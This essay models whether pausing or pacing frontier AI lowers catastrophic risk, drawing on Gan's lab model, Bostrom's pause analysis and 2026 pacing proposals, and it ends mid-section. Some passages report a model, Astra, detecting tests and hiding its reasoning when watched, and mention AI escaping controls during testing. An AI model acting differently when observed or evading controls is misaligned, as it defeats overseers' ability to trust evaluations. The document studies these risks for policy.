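Growth reduces risk along the Kuznets curve because richer societies spend more on safety. If they never do, the hazard may keep rising with technology. Suppose it is 0.1 percent a year now and rises in proportion to the level of technology. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run at any rate of growth, but slower growth delays it. Humanity can expect to last about 130 years if technology grows by 2 percent a year, 200 years if it grows by 1 percent, and 1,000 years if it stops growing.

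If the policy failure is temporary, the best speed of development depends on what ends it. Suppose good policy will eventually arrive and reduce the hazard to zero.

- If it arrives in fifty years regardless of technology, the cumulative hazard until then is 0.086 at 2 percent growth and 0.065 at 1 percent. Slower growth is safer because society has less dangerous technology while it waits.
- If it arrives once society reaches the level of technology that 2 percent growth would produce in fifty years, growth at 1 percent takes a hundred years to get there. The cumulative hazard is 0.172, twice as high as at 2 percent.

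Whether bad policy justifies slowing down depends on what is keeping policy from improving. A slowdown helps if governments need years to negotiate a treaty or train regulators. It does harm if voters would accept the cost of safety once they were richer, because it delays that increase in wealth. A frightening accident might also change policy, but a slowdown could delay the accident as well as the danger.

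In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, even a planner who heavily discounts the future eventually reduces the hazard, so impatience alone doesn't make slower development safer. They conclude that slower technological development lowers total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the extra safety that growth would otherwise bring.

Competition could lead AI companies to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when its expected value is negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that this happens above a critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that size. The model suggests that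 changing the firms' incentives, such as by regulating resources or helping firms make binding commitments, can improve welfare in some settings.

### Slowing AI alone

Delaying frontier AI changes the order in which technologies arrive. If work on vaccines, computer security and AI safety continues during the delay, humanity will be better protected when the same AI arrives. Trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones is called differential technological development, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends it as a way to reduce existential risk from all sources.

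Suppose frontier AI will bring twenty years of risk at 2 percent a year, and each decade of defensive progress before it arrives halves that annual risk. The background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Without a delay, the chance of survival is 67 percent. Stopping all technology for ten years lowers it to 66 percent, because society faces ten more years of background risk without improving its defences. Delaying only AI for ten years raises it to 81 percent.

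Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together, so their argument for speed doesn't settle whether to delay only AI. If AI alone slows down, the hazard at each level of AI can rise or fall.

Delaying AI may also slow defensive progress, because frontier models can help people find software flaws, design vaccines and study other models. If half of the defensive progress in the example needs stronger AI, the ten-year delay brings only five years' worth of better defences, and the chance of survival is 75 percent instead of 81. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the delay lowers total risk as long as more than 4 percent of defensive progress is independent of frontier AI, but that threshold rises to about 42 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a year. The hazard could be that high if people keep getting better at engineering viruses during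 the delay.

Society can also speed up safety research without delaying AI. Gan compares two ways for a lab to find more computing power for this research. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability level but prolongs exposure to state hazard. Taking it from customers doesn't change when each level arrives. In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. Spending more of the safety effort early then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting estimate of the danger. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

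This result shows that some of the benefit people expect from slowing AI might come from spending more on safety. It doesn't show that delay has little value in general, since cuts to capability research matter more if customers are willing to give up more services. In practice, slowing AI and spending more on safety are hard to separate. Gan notes that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can make models more capable.

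### Evidence that would help decide

Nobody can measure how often existential catastrophes happen at different speeds of AI development. The best available evidence would come from smaller AI failures, such as models escaping their developers' controls, and from the progress of safety research. These may not follow the same pattern as existential catastrophes, but they could still rule out some of the assumptions above.

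Researchers could test whether safety improves with time by repeatedly applying new safety methods to the same older model. If new methods keep making a two-year-old model safer, and developing them didn't require stronger models, extra time is useful in itself. A slowdown probably helps much less if most improvements appear only after a stronger model is available.

Estimating ζ requires comparing developers who reach the same capability at different speeds. If ζ is 1, the faster developer will have more serious failures per year but about the same total by the time it reaches that capability. If its total is higher, ζ is probably above 1. A higher yearly count alone does not show this, because the count rises with speed at any ζ above zero. The comparison must also account for slower developers copying the precautions of faster ones.

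Models that stay in use without becoming more capable provide useful evidence about the risk of a halt. If serious failures become rarer as developers repair these models, the state hazard, or the risk over time of staying at that capability level, may be falling. A long halt will be more dangerous than it first appears if failures instead become more common as copies spread and users find new ways to extend the models.

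The Kuznets curve predicts that as AI companies and governments grow richer, they will eventually give up a growing share of their income for safety. If that share stayed flat while revenues multiplied, this would be evidence against the curve. If the share rose only after lengthy legal or diplomatic work, time would matter more than wealth, which would favour a slowdown.

The case for slowing AI alone depends on how much defensive work needs the newest models. Security teams and vaccine developers could help measure this by recording which results they achieved with frontier AI and whether an older model would have been enough. If older models can do most of this work, delaying stronger ones would reduce protection only slightly.

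## How much safety the extra time buys

Whether delaying AI lowers total risk depends mainly on safety productivity, the fraction of later AI hazard that a month or year of safety research removes. At several percent a month, a year of research can remove most of the hazard. The case for slowing AI down therefore depends on this rate being high, but nobody has measured it.

### What the proposals of 2026 expect from the time

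Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. That year's models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, both about building AI well and about how it goes wrong, so he expects a lot from an extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and longer testing.

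In his second essay, Amodei argues that developers' choices determine the size of the risk from building AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Gan considers Amodei's point about today's models a reason for optimism, but doesn't think it gives a regulator a number to rely on.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. It offers four options:

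- **A temporary pause** on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power going to customers.
- **Compute floors**, which reserve minimum shares of computing power. In the example, 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models stronger.
- **A lag on research models**, so that a company can use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.
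- **A monthly risk cap**, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Only the floors reserve computing power for safety research. The pause and the lag provide time but no extra resources, so their value depends on how much researchers learn in that time. Under a cap, companies must wait until the next model is safe enough, so the delay is shorter when safety research is more productive.

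Rivals limit the available time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, or would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models.

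Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated AI research becomes dangerous, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. But they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so for now they mostly recommend preparation.

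### Gan's model of a frontier lab

Gan turns these proposals into a model of a single lab. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the dangerous period that the AI Futures Project describes, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

At full speed, the lab uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research, which makes models stronger, and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up capability research, which runs ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start for the same computing power. Capability therefore rises slowly for the first year and then very fast, and the lab covers the upper half of the range in the last three months.

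Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + g(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, and g(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, which is multiplied by the speed of progress, dF/dt. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both terms in the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

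Another assumption is that safety knowledge stays equally effective as models become stronger, so a method that halves the danger of today's model will halve the danger of every later one, including models much more capable than the people who check them. Under this assumption, early research is very valuable because most of the danger comes from the later models.

Extra computing power for safety research has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, since a lab also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of the lab's computing power that goes to safety research. Raising that share from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. If a paused lab instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, it still learns at half the usual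 speed.

### A twelve-month pause

Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, keeps its usual 5 percent for safety research, and then follows its original path. Gan assumes here that the lab's computing power also stops growing during the pause.

Let k be the rate at which safety knowledge grows each month. The total cumulative hazard with the pause is

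H = h₀ × (1 − e^(−12k))/k + 1.386 × e^(−12k)

where h₀ is the state hazard of the model that stays in use, 0.00235 a month. The first term is the hazard during the wait, which falls as researchers learn. The second is the hazard that remains when development resumes.

Gan sets k at 0.086, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Over 12 months, this lowers the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The wait itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is much less dangerous than those that follow. The total hazard is 0.511, which means a 40 percent risk of catastrophe.

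The table applies the same formula to lower rates, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Later hazard removed per month | Fraction of Gan's rate | Total cumulative hazard with the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 4.2% | 1/2 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 2.1% | 1/4 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 0.9% | 1/10 | 1.28 | 72% |
| 0.17% | about 1/50 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.41 | 76% |

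The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland becomes clear with longer pauses. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. At Gan's rate, a two-year pause leaves an 18 percent risk, a pause of almost three years lowers it to 10 percent, and one of almost four years lowers it to 5 percent. At half that rate, reaching 10 percent takes more than six years.

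The pause reduces the risk much more if the lab also moves its capability research budget to safety. It then learns about 2.2 times as fast, so one year leaves a 15 percent risk and two years leave about 3 percent. In that case, Amodei's extra year or two would be enough. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the same two-year effort leaves a 39 percent risk. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree on the present danger and still disagree about whether two years are enough.

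### The break-even productivity

The pause breaks even when the total hazard is the same with and without it:

h₀ × (1 − e^(−12k))/k + 1.386 × e^(−12k) = 1.386

Moving the last term on the left to the other side gives

h₀ × (1 − e^(−12k))/k = 1.386 × (1 − e^(−12k))

The factor in brackets cancels, which leaves

k = h₀/1.386 = 0.00235/1.386 = 0.0017

Safety research has to remove only about 0.17 percent of the later hazard each month, one-fiftieth of Gan's rate. This adds up to about 2 percent over a year, almost the same as the 2.1 percent found earlier for Gan's scenario with other threats included. The required rate doesn't depend on the length of the pause, which affects only the factor that cancels.

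The break-even rate is the same at any overall level of AI risk, because h₀ is proportional to that level. Someone who accepts the rest of Gan's scenario can therefore be very pessimistic about safety research and still think that an early pause lowers the risk, though not by much. At a tenth of Gan's rate, which is five times the break-even rate, a full year's pause lowers the risk only from 75 to 72 percent.

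The low break-even rate also depends on when the danger comes, because the rate is the state hazard from waiting a month divided by all the hazard still ahead. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so the model in use during the pause adds very little danger. If the same danger were spread evenly over the 18 months, and half of it were still state hazard, the break-even rate would be 1/36, or about 2.8 percent a month, which is 16 times higher but still below Gan's 8.3 percent. A pause later in the period also has a higher break-even rate, because the model in use is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead.

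Gan also finds that a pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. If computing power keeps growing during the 12 months, the lab has four times as much when it resumes and gets through the most dangerous levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage removes 0.201, and the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points. This benefit disappears, and may turn into a loss, if moving fast makes each new step more dangerous. The benefit also comes entirely from speeding up after the pause, so it would be strange to use it to argue for a slowdown.

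Other rules increase the risk when research yields no knowledge. Compute floors that delay AI by up to a year raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. A lag on research models that also delays AI by up to a year raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows the lab most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

### Promising both a cap and a deadline

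Gan considers a regulator who goes beyond promising an improvement and guarantees that the monthly hazard will never exceed a cap and that no level of AI will arrive more than 12 months late. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 0.016 each.

Without any safety research, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. The lab therefore needs enough safety knowledge to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At Gan's fitted rate, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the cap takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of allowed delay.

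If research is less productive, the task takes proportionally longer, reaching 30 months when productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, a lab cannot keep both promises under any policy, because it would run out of time even if it did only safety research. This minimum productivity is about 4.8 percent a month at the usual level of effort, almost 30 times the rate at which a pause becomes worthwhile.

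Even 0.57 may not be enough, since the lab also has to build the models. Gan proposes that the lab put all its computing power into safety research for a year, making no progress on capability, and then follow its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the original full-speed research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The lab uses the other 87.5 percent for safety during the remaining 18 months.

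This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is above 0.57 partly because research uses some of the computing power, but mostly because step hazard doubles the total when the lab builds its last model at full pace, so the lab needs one more halving. Nobody knows whether another plan could succeed with productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have received from AI services in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year share is much smaller because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes late. Gan's model doesn't include the effect on the company, which would have to pay for rapidly growing computing power during those 30 months without selling anything.

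If safety productivity is 0.69 times the fitted value, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. A regulator confident that productivity is at least the fitted value could choose a version that takes much less value from customers, with 7.5 months of learning and some service during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years. Good evidence about safety productivity would therefore be very valuable to customers as well as regulators.

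A monthly cap also does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard reaches the cap only at the end.

A regulator who drops the deadline can still keep the hazard under the cap if productivity is lower, but only with a long delay. Gan also simulates a simpler rule that slows the lab whenever its hazard would exceed the cap. This rule delays AI by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that level and 52 months at a quarter of it.

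### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Gan based the fitted productivity of safety research on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not on data about such research. The group judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented this policy as a 12-month pause and calculated that research productivity would have to be 8.3 percent a month for the pause to leave a 40 percent risk.

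The scenario therefore can't be evidence that a year of delay would greatly reduce the risk, because it assumes that result and derives the productivity from it. Gan acknowledges that his numbers follow from the project's judgments and are not estimates.

The rate depends heavily on how much risk the AI Futures Project expected the policy to leave. The same calculation would have given 3.6 percent a month for an expected risk of 60 percent, and 1.3 percent a month for 70 percent. At either rate, the regulator could not promise both the same cap and the same deadline.

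The break-even rate of 0.17 percent avoids this problem because Gan calculates h₀ without the 40 percent figure. He relies instead on assumptions about how danger rises with capability and how much of that danger is state hazard. Those are judgments too, but they don't assume that waiting helps.

Gan's results also depend on whether early knowledge stays useful. If half of it is lost as models advance over the period, productivity must be higher than the fitted value for both promises to hold when learning comes first and development is then replayed. Such a loss could easily happen. For example, a method for detecting deception may rely on behaviors of current models that later ones don't share.

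The factor e^(−S) also implies that enough research can make every kind of hazard arbitrarily small. If safety research cannot reduce a quarter of the hazard, for instance because some company will always ignore the findings, a year's pause at Gan's rate leaves a 52 percent risk instead of 40 percent, and no pause can bring the risk below 29 percent. Steady progress in the first year would not reveal this limit.

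Amodei's hopes for better operations raise the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness can make AI much more dangerous and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he doubts that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk of much stronger AI acceptable. If he is right, safety work could progress quickly in the first months of a delay, as companies secured their test environments and fixed known faults, but would then slow once only the hard scientific problems remained. The rate of progress in those first months would therefore be far too high an estimate for the rest of the delay.

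### Evidence on the pace of safety research

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei bet that interpretability would be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he worried that AI was advancing too fast to allow that much time. That means 2030 at the earliest, so two extra years would be enough only if dangerous models were otherwise due in 2028 or later, or if the research has sped up since. Amodei does think better models have sped it up, and interpretability isn't the only way to make AI safer.

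Also in 2025, a post on Anthropic's alignment science blog said that solving alignment definitively "could easily take many years". It said that adequate success in time was unlikely, and that researchers were even less likely to know they had succeeded.

These forecasts are about when the work will be finished, but the break-even rule depends on how much each month of work reduces the hazard. Work on a problem that takes 20 years to solve could reduce the hazard by 8 percent every month, or by almost nothing until the last year. Pessimism about solving alignment quickly therefore doesn't show that a short delay is useless, though it is a reason to doubt that a short delay would make the risk very small.

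AI companies hope to speed up safety research by having AI do much of it. Lifland calls their plans "nebulous", and he had already taken them into account when he judged that a year or two won't be enough. In Gan's model, the diminishing returns would limit the benefit. If automation had the same effect as ten times as much computing power for safety, researchers would learn only about twice as fast. The same AI would also speed up capability research, so safety might gain no ground. Automated safety research is a better argument for a pause than for carrying on, because during a pause the automated researchers can work on safety while capability stands still.

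Researchers can count the experiments AI completes and score the resulting methods on a test, but these figures, like the results of safety evaluations, don't measure hazard. To estimate how much a method reduces the hazard, researchers would also need to know whether it will work on later models and whether every developer will use it. If a method catches 90 percent of deceptive answers in a test, but the other 10 percent come from the models most able to cause a catastrophe, it may hardly reduce the hazard. Automating the research could make the figures more misleading, because AI systems could produce methods that do well on the available tests much faster than people could check whether those methods make models safer.

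Tests of the models themselves are also becoming harder to interpret. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

If models can recognise tests, safety research could look productive when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will record misbehaviour in 5 percent of cases. If its successor recognises 90 percent of them, testers will record 1 percent, a fall of four-fifths, even though the successor behaves no better in real use.

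Where measurements are missing, people have drawn graphs of what they expect. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak has published graphs in which aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them from endangering the world. The graphs illustrate his argument and contain no data. Barak thinks humanity would lose control on its present path, and he doesn't know a good way to limit the rate of progress.

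The lack of measurements also makes the monthly risk cap hard to apply, because outside assessors would have to estimate a hazard that nobody can measure. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but he now prefers to pace AI by limiting the computing power used for AI research.

Such a limit would be easier to check, and companies would know in advance roughly how much it would delay them. But the reduction in risk would depend on how productive safety research is. Gan tested his rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe in every case, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The cap lowered it by as much as 74 points in one case but raised it by 24 in another.

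## When to pause, and waiting in order to learn

The calculations so far mostly assume that a month of safety research achieves the same amount whenever it happens. If researchers learn much faster once they can study the dangerous system itself, a short pause then could reduce the risk more than years of earlier delay.

### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he assumes that the launch risk falls slowly. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, then diminishing returns as the easier problems run out.

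| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at the end of the stage, if it was 50% when AGI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | – |
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slow progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% at the lower rate |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | – |

During the burst, a month of waiting removes about 9.5 percent of the launch risk, compared with 0.4 percent before AGI exists if progress is 5 percent a year. The burst rate is close to the 8.3 percent a month in Gan's scenario, but the burst lasts less than four months. Bostrom chose his rates to illustrate the idea and did not base them on data.

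He then calculates which pause is best for people alive today. The next table shows the results when progress in the slow stages is 5 percent a year. The risks in the top row are those of launching AGI today, before any safety work in either phase.

| Years until AGI exists | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
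| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same pause lengths recur because progress slows abruptly 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years after AGI arrives. After each slowdown, another month of waiting lowers the launch risk by less, so a higher risk becomes acceptable. The pauses in Bostrom's results imply that the highest acceptable launch risk is roughly 3 percent during the burst, 10 percent in the following year and 31 percent in the slow stage. If AGI exists now and its launch risk is 20 percent, the burst lowers the risk to 14 percent, which is still above 10 percent, so waiting continues. A year later the risk is just over 10 percent, far below the new limit of 31 percent, so the pause should end.

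These pauses are short largely because the model assumes that living people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year and that future benefits lose another 3 percent of their value each year. If the only drawback of waiting were a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the launch threshold b/(b + k) from Binder's model would apply, and the same system with a 20 percent risk would be worth delaying for about 33 years instead of 1.3.

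### Hurrying to AGI and pausing there

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, and launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk. If the arrival date is fixed, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists and launch after 11.3 years. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do that and launch 1.3 years later. Nobody can build AGI instantly, but the example shows why Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that they should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause before full deployment.

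The faster plan is also more dangerous because it gives up ten years of slow safety progress, which raises the risk at launch from 16 to 26 percent. It still comes out ahead in Bostrom's model because people alive today get the benefits ten years sooner. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival would choose the slower plan even at a background hazard of 1 percent a year, because its chance of success is 75 percent, compared with 73 percent for the faster plan. The case for pausing once AGI exists is more robust because it depends only on the burst of safety progress and applies whether or not developers hurry to reach AGI.

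Bostrom thinks the pause may also be easier to control than the date the AI arrives, which depends heavily on technical difficulty and competition. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. One reader replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely to be true of one in 2026.

Pausing late has a danger that Bostrom's model leaves out. In his calculations, AGI can't cause a catastrophe until someone launches it, so researchers can study it for months at no risk. If it could escape or do serious damage during testing, some of the danger would come before the pause had achieved anything.

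### Hazards that a late pause cannot undo

Gan does count the state hazard during a pause. To find out when a pause is most useful, he compares what a month of waiting would save with what it would cost at each date. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly state hazard of the model in use. A short pause then lowers the total hazard, for each month it lasts, by

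mA − w

At the start of his 18-month scenario, the value of waiting is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. This value falls as the model in use becomes more dangerous, and from month 15.9 a pause raises the risk. Moving all the computing power for capability research to safety research more than doubles the value of the first month, to 0.255, but waiting still becomes harmful at month 16.7.

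Gan also tests assumptions that favor a later pause. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from weak models might lose some of its value as AI advances. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research budget to safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
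|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause leaves people less protected until it starts. It is better only if the extra protection it provides afterward outweighs that loss and any increase in hazard during the pause. In this scenario, waiting for better models helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, pausing at the best start date lowers the risk by three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

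A regulator who has promised to keep the monthly hazard below a cap has less choice about when to start a pause. With the assumptions in the table's last row and a cap of 0.15 a month, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, 12 months of research don't give enough protection for the final models, and if it begins later, the lab has already broken the cap. Since nobody can measure the hazard accurately, a regulator would probably struggle to identify this window of just over two months. With the tighter cap from the previous section, 0.0492 a month, no starting date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

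Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different gains from studying a stronger system. Bostrom assumes that the monthly rate of progress rises more than twentyfold when AGI arrives, while Gan considers a threefold rise spread over the whole period. Their advice is also more similar than it looks, because Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. His results therefore don't show that pausing now, with today's weaker models, would be better than waiting until then. Once AI reaches that point, the choice between pausing and continuing depends on whether researchers could safely contain a stronger model while they studied it.

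### When waiting becomes more dangerous

The background hazard may rise just as a late pause begins. Bostrom worries that systems close to AGI could help people make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of armed drones, undermine political processes or provoke a major war. He expects medical advances to lower death rates more slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach people.

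To test this, Bostrom assumes the annual death rate rises from 2.5 to 5 percent when AGI becomes available. If AGI exists now, the best pause for a system with a 20 percent launch risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. For a system with an 80 percent risk, it falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 years.

The effect can be far larger if the aim is humanity's survival. In the earlier example, the best pause was about 33 years at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If the arrival of near-AGI systems raises that hazard to 1 percent, the best pause falls to 1.3 years. This is a strong argument against a long pause at that stage, provided a successful launch would remove the danger.

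If the extra hazard comes from the spread of near-AGI systems, pausing before they spread would be safer than pausing afterward, because a later pause would leave them in use.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A pause can also help people find out how dangerous a technology is, which is different from making it safer. If researchers learn that a system's launch risk is 2 percent instead of 20, the best decision may change even though the system hasn't.

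Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives with time, from learning by doing, in which it comes from developing or using the technology on a larger scale. They cite *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, as a study of learning by waiting, and work by the economist Joshua Gans (2025) as one of learning by doing.

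People can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting, which is a reason to adopt it gradually. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, laboratory work has a 50 percent chance each year of revealing the danger. If no danger is found, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 11 percent after one year and 3 percent after three. Society can therefore start with limited use and expand it as confidence in the technology's safety grows.

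The argument changes if evidence comes only from use. Without use, the chance of danger stays at 20 percent however long people wait. If full use would have a 50 percent chance of revealing a danger each year, a trial at a tenth of that scale might have a 5 percent chance. A year's trial without bad news would then lower the probability of danger only to 19 percent. In this case, slower adoption delays the evidence along with the harm. Wider use would teach people faster, which is worthwhile if they can reverse the harm but could be disastrous if they can't.

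Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in a model of a firm and a regulator. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo its expansion. The firm wants to expand it further than society would like, because the firm gains more from success or bears less of the harm. The firm may also know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have expanded by each date. The regulator changes future caps as evidence arrives. The firm pays no penalty while it stays below the cap but may not exceed it. They prove that a well-chosen limit gives society the best possible result in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they consider.

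Intuitively, a firm that is more eager than society to proceed will usually slow down voluntarily only for reasons that society shares. For example, if the firm's private tests reveal a danger, society also benefits when the firm holds back. The regulator therefore needs to prevent the firm from going too fast but can safely let it go slower.

Among policies with this guarantee, an adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in may ignore the limit. But the model has only one firm, and the regulator can enforce the limit perfectly. The proof also doesn't establish how tight the limit on AI should be, which depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how bad the harm might be.

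### Bostrom's safety tests

Bostrom adds uncertainty and testing to his multiphase model. When AGI first exists, its launch risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk in the same stages as before.

Researchers run a test each time this work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. A single test does little to distinguish these two systems, but it can help identify one that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

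Safety work before the first test lowers the average risk across the seven possibilities from 50 to 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the decision-maker's estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. After each test, the decision-maker updates the estimate and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

The average delay before launch depends on a system's initial risk, which a fixed date would ignore. When AGI exists from the start and later progress is slow, the average delay is 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1 percent, 4.9 years for one with a risk of 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one with a risk of 99 percent.

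The next table compares the best fixed date with the best policy that responds to tests. In the first two rows, AGI already exists, and only the rate of progress during the five-year slow stage differs.

| Scenario | Average wait, fixed date | Average wait, with tests | Launch risk, fixed date | Launch risk, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% progress in the slow stage | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
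| AGI now, 10% progress in the slow stage | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% progress in the slow stages | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Responding to tests gives better results in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent on his measure of welfare. It never does worse because the tests are free and the decision-maker could ignore them. But in the second row, testing raises the average launch risk, and the policy is better only because people get the benefits of AGI two years sooner. Anyone who wants tests to lower the risk of extinction must therefore use the results with that aim.

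The gains are small partly because the tests are rare. They come about every two months during the burst, but every nine months in the following year and less than once every four years when progress is 5 percent a year. Someone who waits 1.3 years sees only two results. Better or more frequent tests could make waiting much more valuable. Bostrom's model leaves out the possibility that a system can recognise when it is being tested, which would make a pass less informative.

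### When a pause teaches little

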